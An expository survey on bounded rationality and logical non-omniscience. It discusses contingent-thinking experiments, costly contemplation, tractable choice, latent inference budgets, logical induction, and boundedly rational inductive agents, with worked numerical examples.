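In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa (2014) asked people to vote on the colour of a ball. Each subject voted alongside two computers and earned a prize if the majority named the right colour. Only the computers saw the ball. If it was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each could vote blue or red, with probabilities the subject knew.

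The subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which they do only if the ball is blue. So the subject should always vote blue, even if most balls are red. Suppose the ball is red with probability 0.7, and each computer votes blue half the time when the ball is blue. A subject who votes red wins if the ball is red or both computers vote blue, which happens with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775. A subject who votes blue loses only if the ball is blue and both computers vote red, and so wins with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.925.

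Between 50% and 80% of the subjects did not vote strategically, and the mistake persisted despite practice, feedback and hints.

A subject who votes red may have failed to infer "the ball is blue" from "my vote matters", or may have made the different mistake of misunderstanding how the computers vote. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 and 2007 that some behaviour that economists attribute to psychological biases may instead come from subjects misunderstanding the instructions.

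To separate faulty reasoning from different assumptions, the earlier version of Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's paper describes the modeller's background assumptions as a *theory*, a consistent set of statements that contains all its own logical consequences. In their example, the theory is that water above 150 degrees is boiling. An agent who would rather bet that the water is above 150 degrees than that it is boiling may be reasoning badly, or it may be reasoning correctly from a different theory because it is thinking in Fahrenheit.

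If the agent respects every purely logical implication, there is a unique largest part of the modeller's theory whose implications it also respects. An experimenter can therefore recover which instructions a subject understood. This is easier if the subject also satisfies the inequality in the fourth row of the table above, because it then understands exactly those statements in the theory on which it would bet as readily as on a certainty. In the voting experiment, the experimenter could offer a bet on the rule that both computers vote red when the ball is red.

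The method requires the agent to be good at logic and can misdescribe one who isn't. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin give the example of an agent with a single world, where P and Q are each true but "P and Q" is not. This agent is certain of P. But given P, "P and Q" follows from Q, and the agent doesn't infer it. So the theory that the method recovers omits P, although the agent's only problem is combining two statements. The fourth-row inequality avoids this error by excluding the agent, which assumes that people can combine what they know. A voter who is sure of every rule but runs out of time before combining them violates that assumption.

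Esponda and Vespa's experiment provides better evidence on this point. They compared subjects who had to imagine the computers' votes with subjects who saw the votes before casting their own. People were much better at drawing information from actual events than from hypothetical ones, so Esponda and Vespa concluded that this difficulty with hypothetical events is the main source of the mistakes. A person who misunderstood the computers' rules would have trouble in both cases.

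Ten years later, Esponda and Vespa made a similar comparison across a broad class of problems where a person's choice affects the payoff in some states but not in others. *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (2024) reports that people choose differently when a "contingent" presentation directs their attention to the states where the choice matters, and that this difference explains much of several well-known anomalies, including overbidding in auctions and Ellsberg's paradox. This makes it harder to interpret choices in Ellsberg's urn problem as a dislike of unknown odds. The model with an intersection of states fits the choices of a cautious person who sees all the logical relations, but many of the people who make these choices may have failed to think the cases through. *Cognitive Limitations* surveys the growing number of experiments of this kind and outlines how to test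 for such failures in new settings.

Voting red is a dominated choice, because it never does better than voting blue and sometimes does worse. The 2026 version of Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's paper explains how an agent can arrive at such a choice by misreading a description. Let the agent be someone who thinks that "teller" excludes feminists, and let W be a world where "teller and feminist" and "not a teller" are both true. It has to choose between two options:

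| Option | Pays 'high' amount if | Pays 'low' amount if |
|---|---|---|
| f | "Teller": $4 | "Not a teller": $2 |
| g | "Teller" or "teller and feminist": $3 | "Not a teller": $1 |

To anyone with correct logic, f pays a dollar more than g whether or not Linda is a teller. But at W, where f pays $2, both of g's conditions are true, so the agent can't tell whether g would pay $3 or $1. If it gives W a probability above one half and assumes that g pays $3 there, g has the higher expected payoff. The model's agent is cautious and prefers f only if f is better however g's payoff at W is read, so it can no longer rule out g.

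No such misreading can justify g if f is *obviously* dominant, meaning that the worst payoff from f is at least as good as the best payoff from g. An observer who sees someone reject an obviously dominant option therefore needs another explanation, such as a different goal.

### Collecting the choices

Lipman had good reason to doubt that anyone could observe enough conditional preferences to test his theory conclusively, partly because an agent can't unhear a statement. Ten compatible statements produce 1,024 information sets, but an observer who reveals the statements one at a time sees the agent's choices at only 11 of them, including the one before the agent hears anything. Even for the chain reasoner, the choices after hearing only a and after hearing only b have to come from different occasions.

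The observer can use different people for different information sets, but then has to assume that they reason alike. An observer who instead gives one person a series of similar puzzles has to assume that the puzzles are equally hard and that practice makes no difference. Even asking the same question twice may not help, since Marina Agranov, Paul Healy and Kirby Nielsen (2020) found that people deliberately vary their answers across identical decision problems. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen attribute at least part of this variation to difficulty with contingent thinking.

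People treat imagined information differently from information they have received. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, found that contingent thinking leads to significant departures from Bayesian updating, partly because people perceive hypothetical signals as less informative. Comparing several contingencies also makes the task harder when the signals are asymmetric. Asking people in advance what they would choose after each piece of information is more convenient, but it may therefore show how they plan without showing how they respond when the information arrives.

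A question can also change the reasoning it is meant to measure. Suppose an observer tests whether an agent perceives that "teller and feminist" implies "teller" by offering one bet on "teller and feminist" and another on "teller" alone. Seeing the bets side by side may make the implication obvious. The observer would then record that the agent perceives it, although the agent did not before seeing the bets.

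Piermont and Zuazo-Garin distinguish such a realization from ordinary learning. When an agent learns an event, it rules out worlds. When it realizes that one statement implies another, it keeps all its worlds but more statements become true at them. Suppose an agent takes each statement about Linda to exclude the others:

| World | True before the realization | True after the realization |
|---|---|---|
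| 1 | Teller | Teller |
| 2 | Teller and feminist | Teller and feminist, teller, feminist |
| 3 | Feminist | Feminist |
| 4 | None of these | None of these |

The four worlds now match the four consistent states. The agent has learned nothing about Linda, but it will no longer pay to add "teller and feminist" to a bet on "teller". In principle, an observer can detect this change from the bets alone, because Piermont and Zuazo-Garin characterize both kinds of change by how the agent's preferences before the change must relate to its preferences afterwards.

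They also show that learning an event never worsens an agent's grasp of implications. If ψ is true in every world where φ is, this remains so after the agent discards some worlds. This fits experiments in which people reason better once some uncertainty is resolved. But the result excludes agents who reason worse after learning more, such as one that uses its only reasoning step on the new information. If extra information makes people miss conclusions they would otherwise draw, this is evidence that their resources are limited, and a model in which learning only removes worlds cannot account for it.

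### Effort that responds to stakes

In Savage's example, a person betting on a remote digit of pi thinks harder for a dollar than for a penny. This violates the assumption that an agent's choices all reflect the same amount of thought, but it is also useful evidence, because we can infer from the stakes at which someone begins to think how burdensome they find it.

Lipman sketches a way to use this in the conclusion of his 1999 paper. He would split each information set into facts about the world and a statement of the agent's options. One first derives a subjective state space as before, holding the options fixed, then changes the options and sees how the state space changes. An agent should compute more, and so have a more refined state space, when information is worth more to it, so the changes would reveal the cost of computation.

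For example, the box with the digit of √2 holds $200, but a risk-neutral agent that has computed nothing thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is empty. Suppose computing the digit would cost this agent the equivalent of $12 in effort.

- At a price of $185, it would not buy without computing, since it values the box at $180. Computing offers a 0.9 chance of a $15 profit, which is worth $13.50. So the agent computes, finds that the box is full, and buys.
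- At a price of $190, computing is worth only 0.9 × $10 = $9, so the agent refuses the box without computing.

In general, it buys below about $186.67 and refuses above that. An agent that never computes and is 93⅓% sure that the box is full does the same, because it values the box at 93⅓% × $200 ≈ $186.67. At these stakes, we can't tell from the price alone whether an agent refuses because of the cost of computing or because it doubts that the box is full. But suppose the box holds $2,000. At a price of $1,900, computing is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90, so the agent with a computing cost of $12 computes and buys. The agent that never computes values the box at about $1,867 and refuses. Raising the stakes therefore lets us distinguish the two agents, provided that both remain neutral towards risk.

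Lipman's sketch requires more data than this example. For each set of options, he needs the agent's ranking of all acts to derive a state space. But an agent facing a particular set shows only which option in it seems best. To learn how it ranks the others, an observer has to offer different options, which may change how much the agent thinks.

Haluk Ergin and Todd Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, avoid this problem by studying an earlier choice, in which the agent picks a *menu* of options and will choose from the menu later. Their agent is uncertain about its own tastes and can find out more by contemplation, at a cost. It values a menu A at

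V(A) = max over m of [E_m(utility of the best option in A) − c(m)].

Each m is a way of contemplating, and c(m) is its cost. Each m gives the probabilities of the utility functions the agent may end up with.

The behavioural sign of such costs is *aversion to contingent planning*, meaning that the agent would rather know which menu it faces before it starts to think. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the earlier offer of the box at $185 stands. If the agent has to commit itself before the toss, it will need the digit only half the time, so computing is worth $6.75 but costs $12, and the agent commits to refusing. If it hears the result first, it computes only when the offer stands, with an expected net gain of $1.50 in that case. Because the offer stands half the time, hearing the result first is worth 75 cents to the agent. An agent with no computing costs would not pay to hear it first.

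Ergin and Sarver show that preferences over menus determine both the available distributions of utility functions and their costs, once the model drops the underlying state space. They dropped it because choices cannot identify the state space and the signals separately, much as in Lipman's theory. Their result goes some way towards a theory that allows for the cost of thinking, which Savage doubted was possible. But their agent is uncertain about its tastes and must anticipate what contemplation might reveal and what it will cost, foresight that Lipman's theory does not require.

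Aversion to contingent planning also makes it harder to collect choices in advance. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent in advance what it would choose after each of eight possible announcements, only one of which will be made, chosen at random. The agent's incentive to think about each case is then an eighth of what it would be after the announcement, so the agent may look less capable than it is.

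### Testing whether choices are tractable

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman (2011), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, show that if some utility function fits a consumer's observed purchases, then so does one that is easy to maximize at every set of prices and every income. The result covers indivisible goods, for which finding the best affordable combination can be as hard as any problem in NP. An observer with only purchase data therefore cannot refute the claim that a consumer maximizes utility by arguing that the maximization would take too long.

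A crude version of the idea is simple. Suppose that the observed purchases contain no cycles, in which the shopper chooses x when y is affordable, y when z is affordable, and z when x is affordable. We can then rank the purchased bundles so that each one is above every other purchased bundle that was affordable at the time. Let the utility of any bundle be the rank of the best purchased bundle it contains. To maximize this utility, the shopper goes down the list and takes the first bundle it can afford, which reproduces every observed purchase. (This shopper gets nothing from extra goods that don't complete a better bundle on the list, so economists would want a less artificial function.)

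The list is a lookup table, and it can fit the data because the data are finite. The theorem shows only that real shoppers' purchases can't refute the claim that they have easy utility functions, not that the claim is true. A complexity result about one utility function is therefore no evidence against utility maximization in general.

Modibo Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022) finds that tractability has consequences for behaviour. The paper requires an agent's whole rule of choice to be tractable, even as the problems grow. If such an agent also maximizes expected utility, then, on standard conjectures in complexity theory, it behaves as if it were using a form of *choice bracketing*, dividing a large decision into parts and dealing with each separately. Someone deciding whether to buy each of 30 items faces more than a billion combinations. If the value of each item can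 depend on all the others, there may be no quick way to find the best combination. But if the values add up, 30 separate decisions are enough.

These two results are compatible because they concern different evidence. No finite list of purchases can show that a consumer's choices are intractable. Camara's theorem applies to a rule that covers unboundedly many problems, so an observer who uses it must assume that the pattern in the observed choices would continue.

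Camara also shows that an agent with limited computing power can be objectively better off using heuristics that look irrational to an outside observer. Such an agent may violate expected utility because it is using its limited resources well, so it is risky to assume, as many models do, that a limited agent will still satisfy the usual conditions on preferences.

### Estimating a budget

An observer who assumes how an agent reasons can infer from its choices how much reasoning it does. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas assume that each agent runs a known algorithm that improves its answer step by step until the agent's reasoning budget runs out. The budget is *latent*, meaning that the observer does not see it and has to infer both the budget and the agent's goals from the agent's actions.

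For each possible budget, the model predicts how likely the agent is to take each action. Researchers then find the goals and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most likely. The usual alternative assumes that agents value every action correctly but choose with some random error, picking better actions more often. Jacob and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks: inferring people's destinations from their routes, inferring what speakers mean from what they say, and predicting moves in human chess games. The budget model did as well as the alternative or better. Its estimated budgets also correlated with measures of players' skill, partners' skill and task difficulty.

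The chain reasoner shows how the effects of a budget differ from those of random errors. If the stakes are the same, an agent that makes random errors should fail to take the bet on c about as often after hearing b as after hearing a. The chain reasoner always takes the bet after hearing b and always refuses it after hearing a. If we assume it has the rules "from a infer b" and "from b infer c", and each application takes one step, these two choices imply that its budget is exactly one step.

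That estimate depends on the assumptions. If each application used two units, a budget of two or three would produce the same choices. If the agent could reach c from a directly but lacked the time for some other reason, the estimate would measure something else. An observer who assumes the wrong algorithm still gets an estimate. A correlation between the estimate and skill doesn't show that the algorithm is right, because better players would probably get higher estimates under many different algorithms.

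The observer could try to relax these assumptions and let the simplest explanation win. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this fails when both the agent's goals and its way of pursuing them are unknown. They describe an agent as a pair, consisting of a reward function, which says what it wants, and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. Every complete pattern of behaviour fits many pairs, including these:

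| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Rewards exactly the observed behaviour |
| Perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option | Penalizes exactly the observed behaviour |
| Ignores rewards and follows the observed pattern | Zero for everything |

We can't decide between these pairs by observing more behaviour, because they all imply the same actions in every situation. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't identify the correct one either. We can specify any pair in the table by describing the behaviour and adding a few words. Any pair that fits the behaviour must be at least about as complex as the behaviour, since one can compute the behaviour from it. So the pairs in the table are always close to the simplest available, while an accurate account of a person's goals and cognitive limits may be considerably longer.

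Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what the agent wants or which of its actions are mistakes, and cannot get them from observations alone. The inference that the agent missed a deduction when it refused to pay $190 for the box already relied on two such assumptions: that the agent believed what was on the blackboard, and that it preferred more money to less.

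## Probabilities for agents that have not finished reasoning

Some theories are about which probabilities or choices are reasonable for an agent that has done only part of its reasoning. They take this partial reasoning as given instead of using the agent's choices to infer how it reasons.

### Coherence with what the agent has worked out

One argument for the laws of probability concerns *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an agent accepts but that together lose it money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti argued that an agent avoids them only if its degrees of belief are *coherent*, meaning that they obey those laws. But Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can also profit by knowing a logical fact that the agent doesn't. An agent that values the box with the digit of √2 at $180 would sell it for $185 to someone who has computed the digit and knows the box holds $200. To be safe from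 every such buyer, the agent would have to be logically omniscient. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) reports that both Hacking and Eells wanted weaker conditions for this reason.

Ordinary coherence requires P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, but Hacking's 1967 proposal requires this only once the agent has worked out the implication. An agent that knows exactly one of the ten digits is correct must give them probabilities that add to 1. Until it computes the digit, it may give each a probability of one tenth and refuse to pay $190 for the box.

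The condition also permits the chain reasoner's bets. After hearing a, the chain reasoner has worked out b but not c, so it may be sure of b and give c a probability of 0.5. After hearing b, it has worked out c and must be sure of it. This result depends on what counts as "worked out". If the agent's rule "from b infer c" counts as an implication it already knows, then P(b) ≤ P(c), and an agent that is sure of b must also be sure of c. Because ≤ is transitive, such inequalities cannot represent non-transitive inference.

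Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 to require coherence only over a limited stock of sentences and inferences. For the box, the stock could contain the ten statements about the digit and the fact that exactly one of them is true, but not the long computation. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over the ten statements then values the box at $180. The chain reasoner is harder to represent. If the stock contains the inferences from a to b and from b to c, then P(a) ≤ P(b) ≤ P(c), so an agent certain of a must also be certain of c. To represent the chain reasoner, the modeller has to change the stock between occasions, including only the first inference after the agent hears a and only the second after it hears b.

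Neither condition determines what the agent should believe before it has found a proof. An agent could assign probability 0.91 to the digit being 1 and 0.01 to each of the other nine digits. These probabilities add up to 1, and under them the box is worth only $18. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to methods that don't require P(A) ≤ P(B) until the agent has proved that A implies B. They want a principled way to assign probabilities when the agent suspects a logical relationship but hasn't proved it.

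### A market in sentences

Their answer, *logical induction*, describes an agent's beliefs as prices in a market that never closes:

1. On each day n, the agent assigns every sentence φ of a formal language a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. At a price of 0.5, the agent will buy or sell shares for 50 cents.
2. A slow *deductive process* adds theorems to a list. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
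3. *Traders* buy and sell at the agent's prices. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, and it is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.
4. After each day's trading, we value a trader's holdings in every world that the list has not yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

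A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the theorem joins the list on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than about $5 at risk. Once the theorem is on the list, every share the trader holds is worth $1, and the trader gains another 50 cents every day without end, so it exploits the market.

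A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. For example, it could pay $5 for ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the holdings are worth at least $10.

The worlds here are assignments of truth values that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make everything on the list true. They may violate any deeper logical truth that is not yet on the list, so some of them are impossible worlds. Deduction gradually removes these.

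A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this restriction, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" by buying it below 50 cents and selling it otherwise. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a logical inductor for any deductive process. Roughly, their algorithm combines more and more traders into one, and each day searches for prices at which the combined trader makes no trades.

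### The limit and a given day

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, so every theorem has a price of 1 and P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A provably implies B. In the limit, the agent is logically omniscient about the theory that its deductive process lists.

A logical inductor eventually believes every theorem, as would a program that believed only what it had proved, but it also learns patterns before it has proofs of them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far longer to run on each new input, and there is no general proof that its output is always 0, 1 or 2. The sentence "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, but confirming it requires running the program. The sentence's price on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If the price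 kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the program to finish and gain more than 5 cents.

Logical inductors treat remote digits of π similarly. Suppose the digits in a sequence are too remote for anyone to compute in time, and no efficient method can pick out digits among them that are 7 more or less often than one time in ten. The price of "the nth digit in this sequence is a 7" on day n then approaches 10 cents. This gives a reason for the value of one tenth, which the conditions of Hacking and Gaifman merely allow.

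To apply the theory to the chain reasoner, suppose each day brings a new number game with statements aₙ, bₙ and cₙ, where aₙ implies bₙ and bₙ implies cₙ. If the price of aₙ stayed near $1 and that of cₙ near 50 cents, a trader could sell a share in aₙ and buy one in cₙ each day. Since cₙ is true whenever aₙ is, the trader would gain about 50 cents a day once the deductive process had established the implication. A logical inductor can therefore make the chain reasoner's mistake on any finite number of days, but not on infinitely many.

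The effect of hearing something also changes in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom produces a logical inductor for a deductive process that includes the axiom. So the agent's price for *c* approaches $1 whether it hears *a* alone or both *a* and *b*. Hearing *b* can save the agent some reasoning for a while, but this advantage eventually disappears.

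The criterion guarantees nothing about prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. One could set the price of every sentence to 0 on the 23rd day, for example. The criterion also doesn't limit how long an agent may take to learn a pattern. The price of "the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1" must eventually approach 0, but it could be 99 cents on the day someone offers the agent the box. The result about remote digits doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the long run of a sequence.

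Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing what to reason about. They acknowledge that it doesn't meet a demand they trace to Savage's 1967 paper, for a method that reasons about the claims relevant to a decision while using as few resources as possible. Logical induction thus allows for uncertainty about mathematics, as Hacking wanted, but leaves open Savage's question about the resources that thinking uses.

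### Judging choices by their rewards

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea directly to choices. In each round, their agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and then receives the actual reward. The agent cares only about the current round.

They judge the agent against a class of *hypotheses*, such as all rules that a program can compute within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

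- *No overestimation*: in the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- *Coverage*: if the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have grounds for doing so. It has to test the hypothesis by choosing what it recommends in some rounds, and in those tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Both conditions are needed. An agent could satisfy the first by always estimating 0, but it would then reject every hypothesis that promises a positive reward, even if following it would earn that reward.

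Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the criterion with bets on binary digits of π. In round t, the agent can take a sure reward x_t or a bet that pays the 2^t-th digit, which is 0 or 1. Assume that the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance. The argument has four steps:

1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises exactly x_t. It never breaks its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are at least x_t.
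2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. In tests it earns 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and for any other promise below one half.
3. In the limit, then, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the larger of x_t and one half. Because it does not overestimate, its average reward must match these estimates.
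4. An agent that cannot predict the digits earns this much only if it almost always bets on the digit when x_t is below one half and takes the sure reward when x_t is above one half.

The agent learns to make the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer who considers 0 and 1 equally likely, although the criterion contains no probabilities.

We can test the chain reasoner in the same way. Suppose it hears a in every round and chooses between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if c is true. The hypothesis "take the bet and expect 1" always predicts the reward correctly. An agent that refuses the bet forever either rejects this hypothesis without grounds or overestimates its own rewards, so it violates the criterion. The reasoner can satisfy the criterion without deducing anything, by noticing that the bet pays whenever it hears a, so its success in these bets wouldn't show that it infers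 b from a or c from b.

To prove that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Small regular allowances ensure that the agent keeps testing the hypotheses it rejects.

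This agent unavoidably needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If it were as fast as they are, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

The theory does not define rewards for options that the agent did not choose, because Oesterheld and colleagues also want to cover problems where rewards depend on how the agent reasons. In one example, the first option has a reward of 1/2, and the second has a reward of 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option would know its choice in advance, but the other option would then be better, so no such agent exists. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option,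 because the second gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

### A folk theorem

A *folk theorem* in game theory typically shows that a wide range of outcomes can persist when players meet repeatedly, usually because they fear later retaliation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for boundedly rational inductive agents that reason about each other, even though these agents ignore later rounds. For any joint pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed option, some pair of these agents will settle into a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, if the hypotheses include the simplest fixed rules, each agent's long-run average reward is at least the amount it could guarantee itself.

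The following version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the proof works. The numbers are one player's rewards.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

A player can guarantee itself a reward of 0.2 by defecting. Suppose that both players cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate a reward of 0.5. In the remaining rounds, one player tests an option while the other defects. Cooperation alone contributes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to each player's average reward, so neither player overestimates.

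When a hypothesis recommends defection and promises a reward of 0.9, each test yields only 0.2, so the hypothesis's record falls by 0.7 every time and the player may keep rejecting it. Because the test rounds are random, large promises cannot be confined to the rounds without tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues find this result compelling because it lets rational agents cooperate where some other theories of learning lead to defection. The result also shows how permissive the criterion is. In most rounds the other player cooperates and defection would yield 1, but these agents test defection only when it yields 0.2. They have grounds for rejecting the hypothesis only because of when they tested it.

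### What replaces the states

These four approaches replace the fixed set of worlds that representation theorems use, and they differ on whether an agent may have the chain reasoner's intransitive pattern of certainty.

| Approach | In place of a fixed set of worlds | May the agent have this pattern of certainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The implications the agent has worked out so far | Yes, if it has worked out only one link on each occasion |
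| Gaifman | A limited stock of sentences and inferences | Only if the stock changes with what the agent hears |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Worlds that deduction has not yet ruled out | Yes on any given day, but not in the limit |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Hypotheses about which options pay | The criterion concerns rewards, not certainty |

The patterns that Lipman's theory excludes are therefore no obstacle here, but these theories, unlike Savage's, do not define belief by preference. In logical induction, an algorithm produces the probabilities. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) interpret a price both as a degree of belief and as a stance on which bets are desirable. This interpretation connects prices to choices by stipulation, and no theorem recovers the prices from the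 agent's preferences.

The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues stays closer to behaviour, but it takes both the rewards and the agent's estimates as given. If an agent always bets on the digit, we can't tell from its choices whether it estimates one half every time or alternates between 0 and 1. Both patterns satisfy the first condition, and only coverage of the right hypotheses rules out the alternating one.

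Oesterheld and colleagues report that the two theories can't be combined by having an agent maximize expected utility with a logical inductor's prices, because the agent would need sound beliefs about what would happen if it chose differently. Choosing partly at random would help, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it. Their own criterion avoids beliefs about choices the agent doesn't make, but they leave open whether a stronger version could also imply coherence.

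### A single decision

Suppose someone offers an agent the box once, for $190. A theory that constrains only behavior in the limit does not tell the agent whether to buy. Logical inductors remain logical inductors whatever prices they assign that day. Boundedly rational inductive agents also still meet their criterion if they choose or estimate differently that day, provided this does not affect later problems and rewards. Altering finitely many choices and estimates does not change the long-run averages and shifts each hypothesis's record by only a finite amount. For the same reason, no finite series of choices can show that an agent violates either criterion.

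Oesterheld and colleagues reply that nothing better is possible. They say no theory can tell us how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture. They don't prove this, but lookup tables provide some support for it. A program can store the answer to any single question, so a standard for single decisions has to specify which programs the agent could have used.

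Stuart Russell and his co-authors took this approach in the 1990s with *bounded optimality*, the criterion that an agent should run the best program in a limited set. Oesterheld and colleagues object that finding this program is generally hard, whereas they can construct agents that satisfy their own criterion. But they concede that these agents behave reasonably only in the limit.

Their claim is too strong if it means that no standard applies to a single decision. Hacking's condition does apply, because an agent violates it by giving each of the ten digits a probability of one half while knowing that only one can be correct. But the condition doesn't determine which coherent probabilities the agent should have.

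Another reply is to treat the single decision as one of many. The 10,000th digit of √2 is one of a long series of digits, and an agent that has bet on thousands of them has a reason to value the box at $180. Garrabrant and colleagues study sequences partly because a sentence's relations to similar sentences can make its probability reasonable. But every sentence belongs to many sequences. The statement that a program outputs 17 for input 32 belongs to one sequence in which the input varies and another in which the output varies, and these may suggest different probabilities. Even with the right sequence, the theorems don't establish whether the agent has seen enough of it.

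One could also judge the particular algorithm instead of the criterion, since an algorithm can have guarantees for a finite number of rounds. In the auction, the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n, so after 1,000 rounds the agent has overestimated its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

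But the same allowances can make learning extremely slow. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends an option that always pays 0.4 and promises exactly that, while the hundredth recommends one that always pays 1. The hundredth can't win an auction until it has saved more than 0.4. If no other hypothesis interferes, this takes a number of rounds with over 1,700 digits.

With allowances of 1/(√n × i²), which also meet the conditions of the proof, it takes about 4 million rounds, but the limit on overestimation after 1,000 rounds rises to about 0.1. Both agents satisfy the criterion, so the modeller has to decide how much overestimation to accept in exchange for faster learning.
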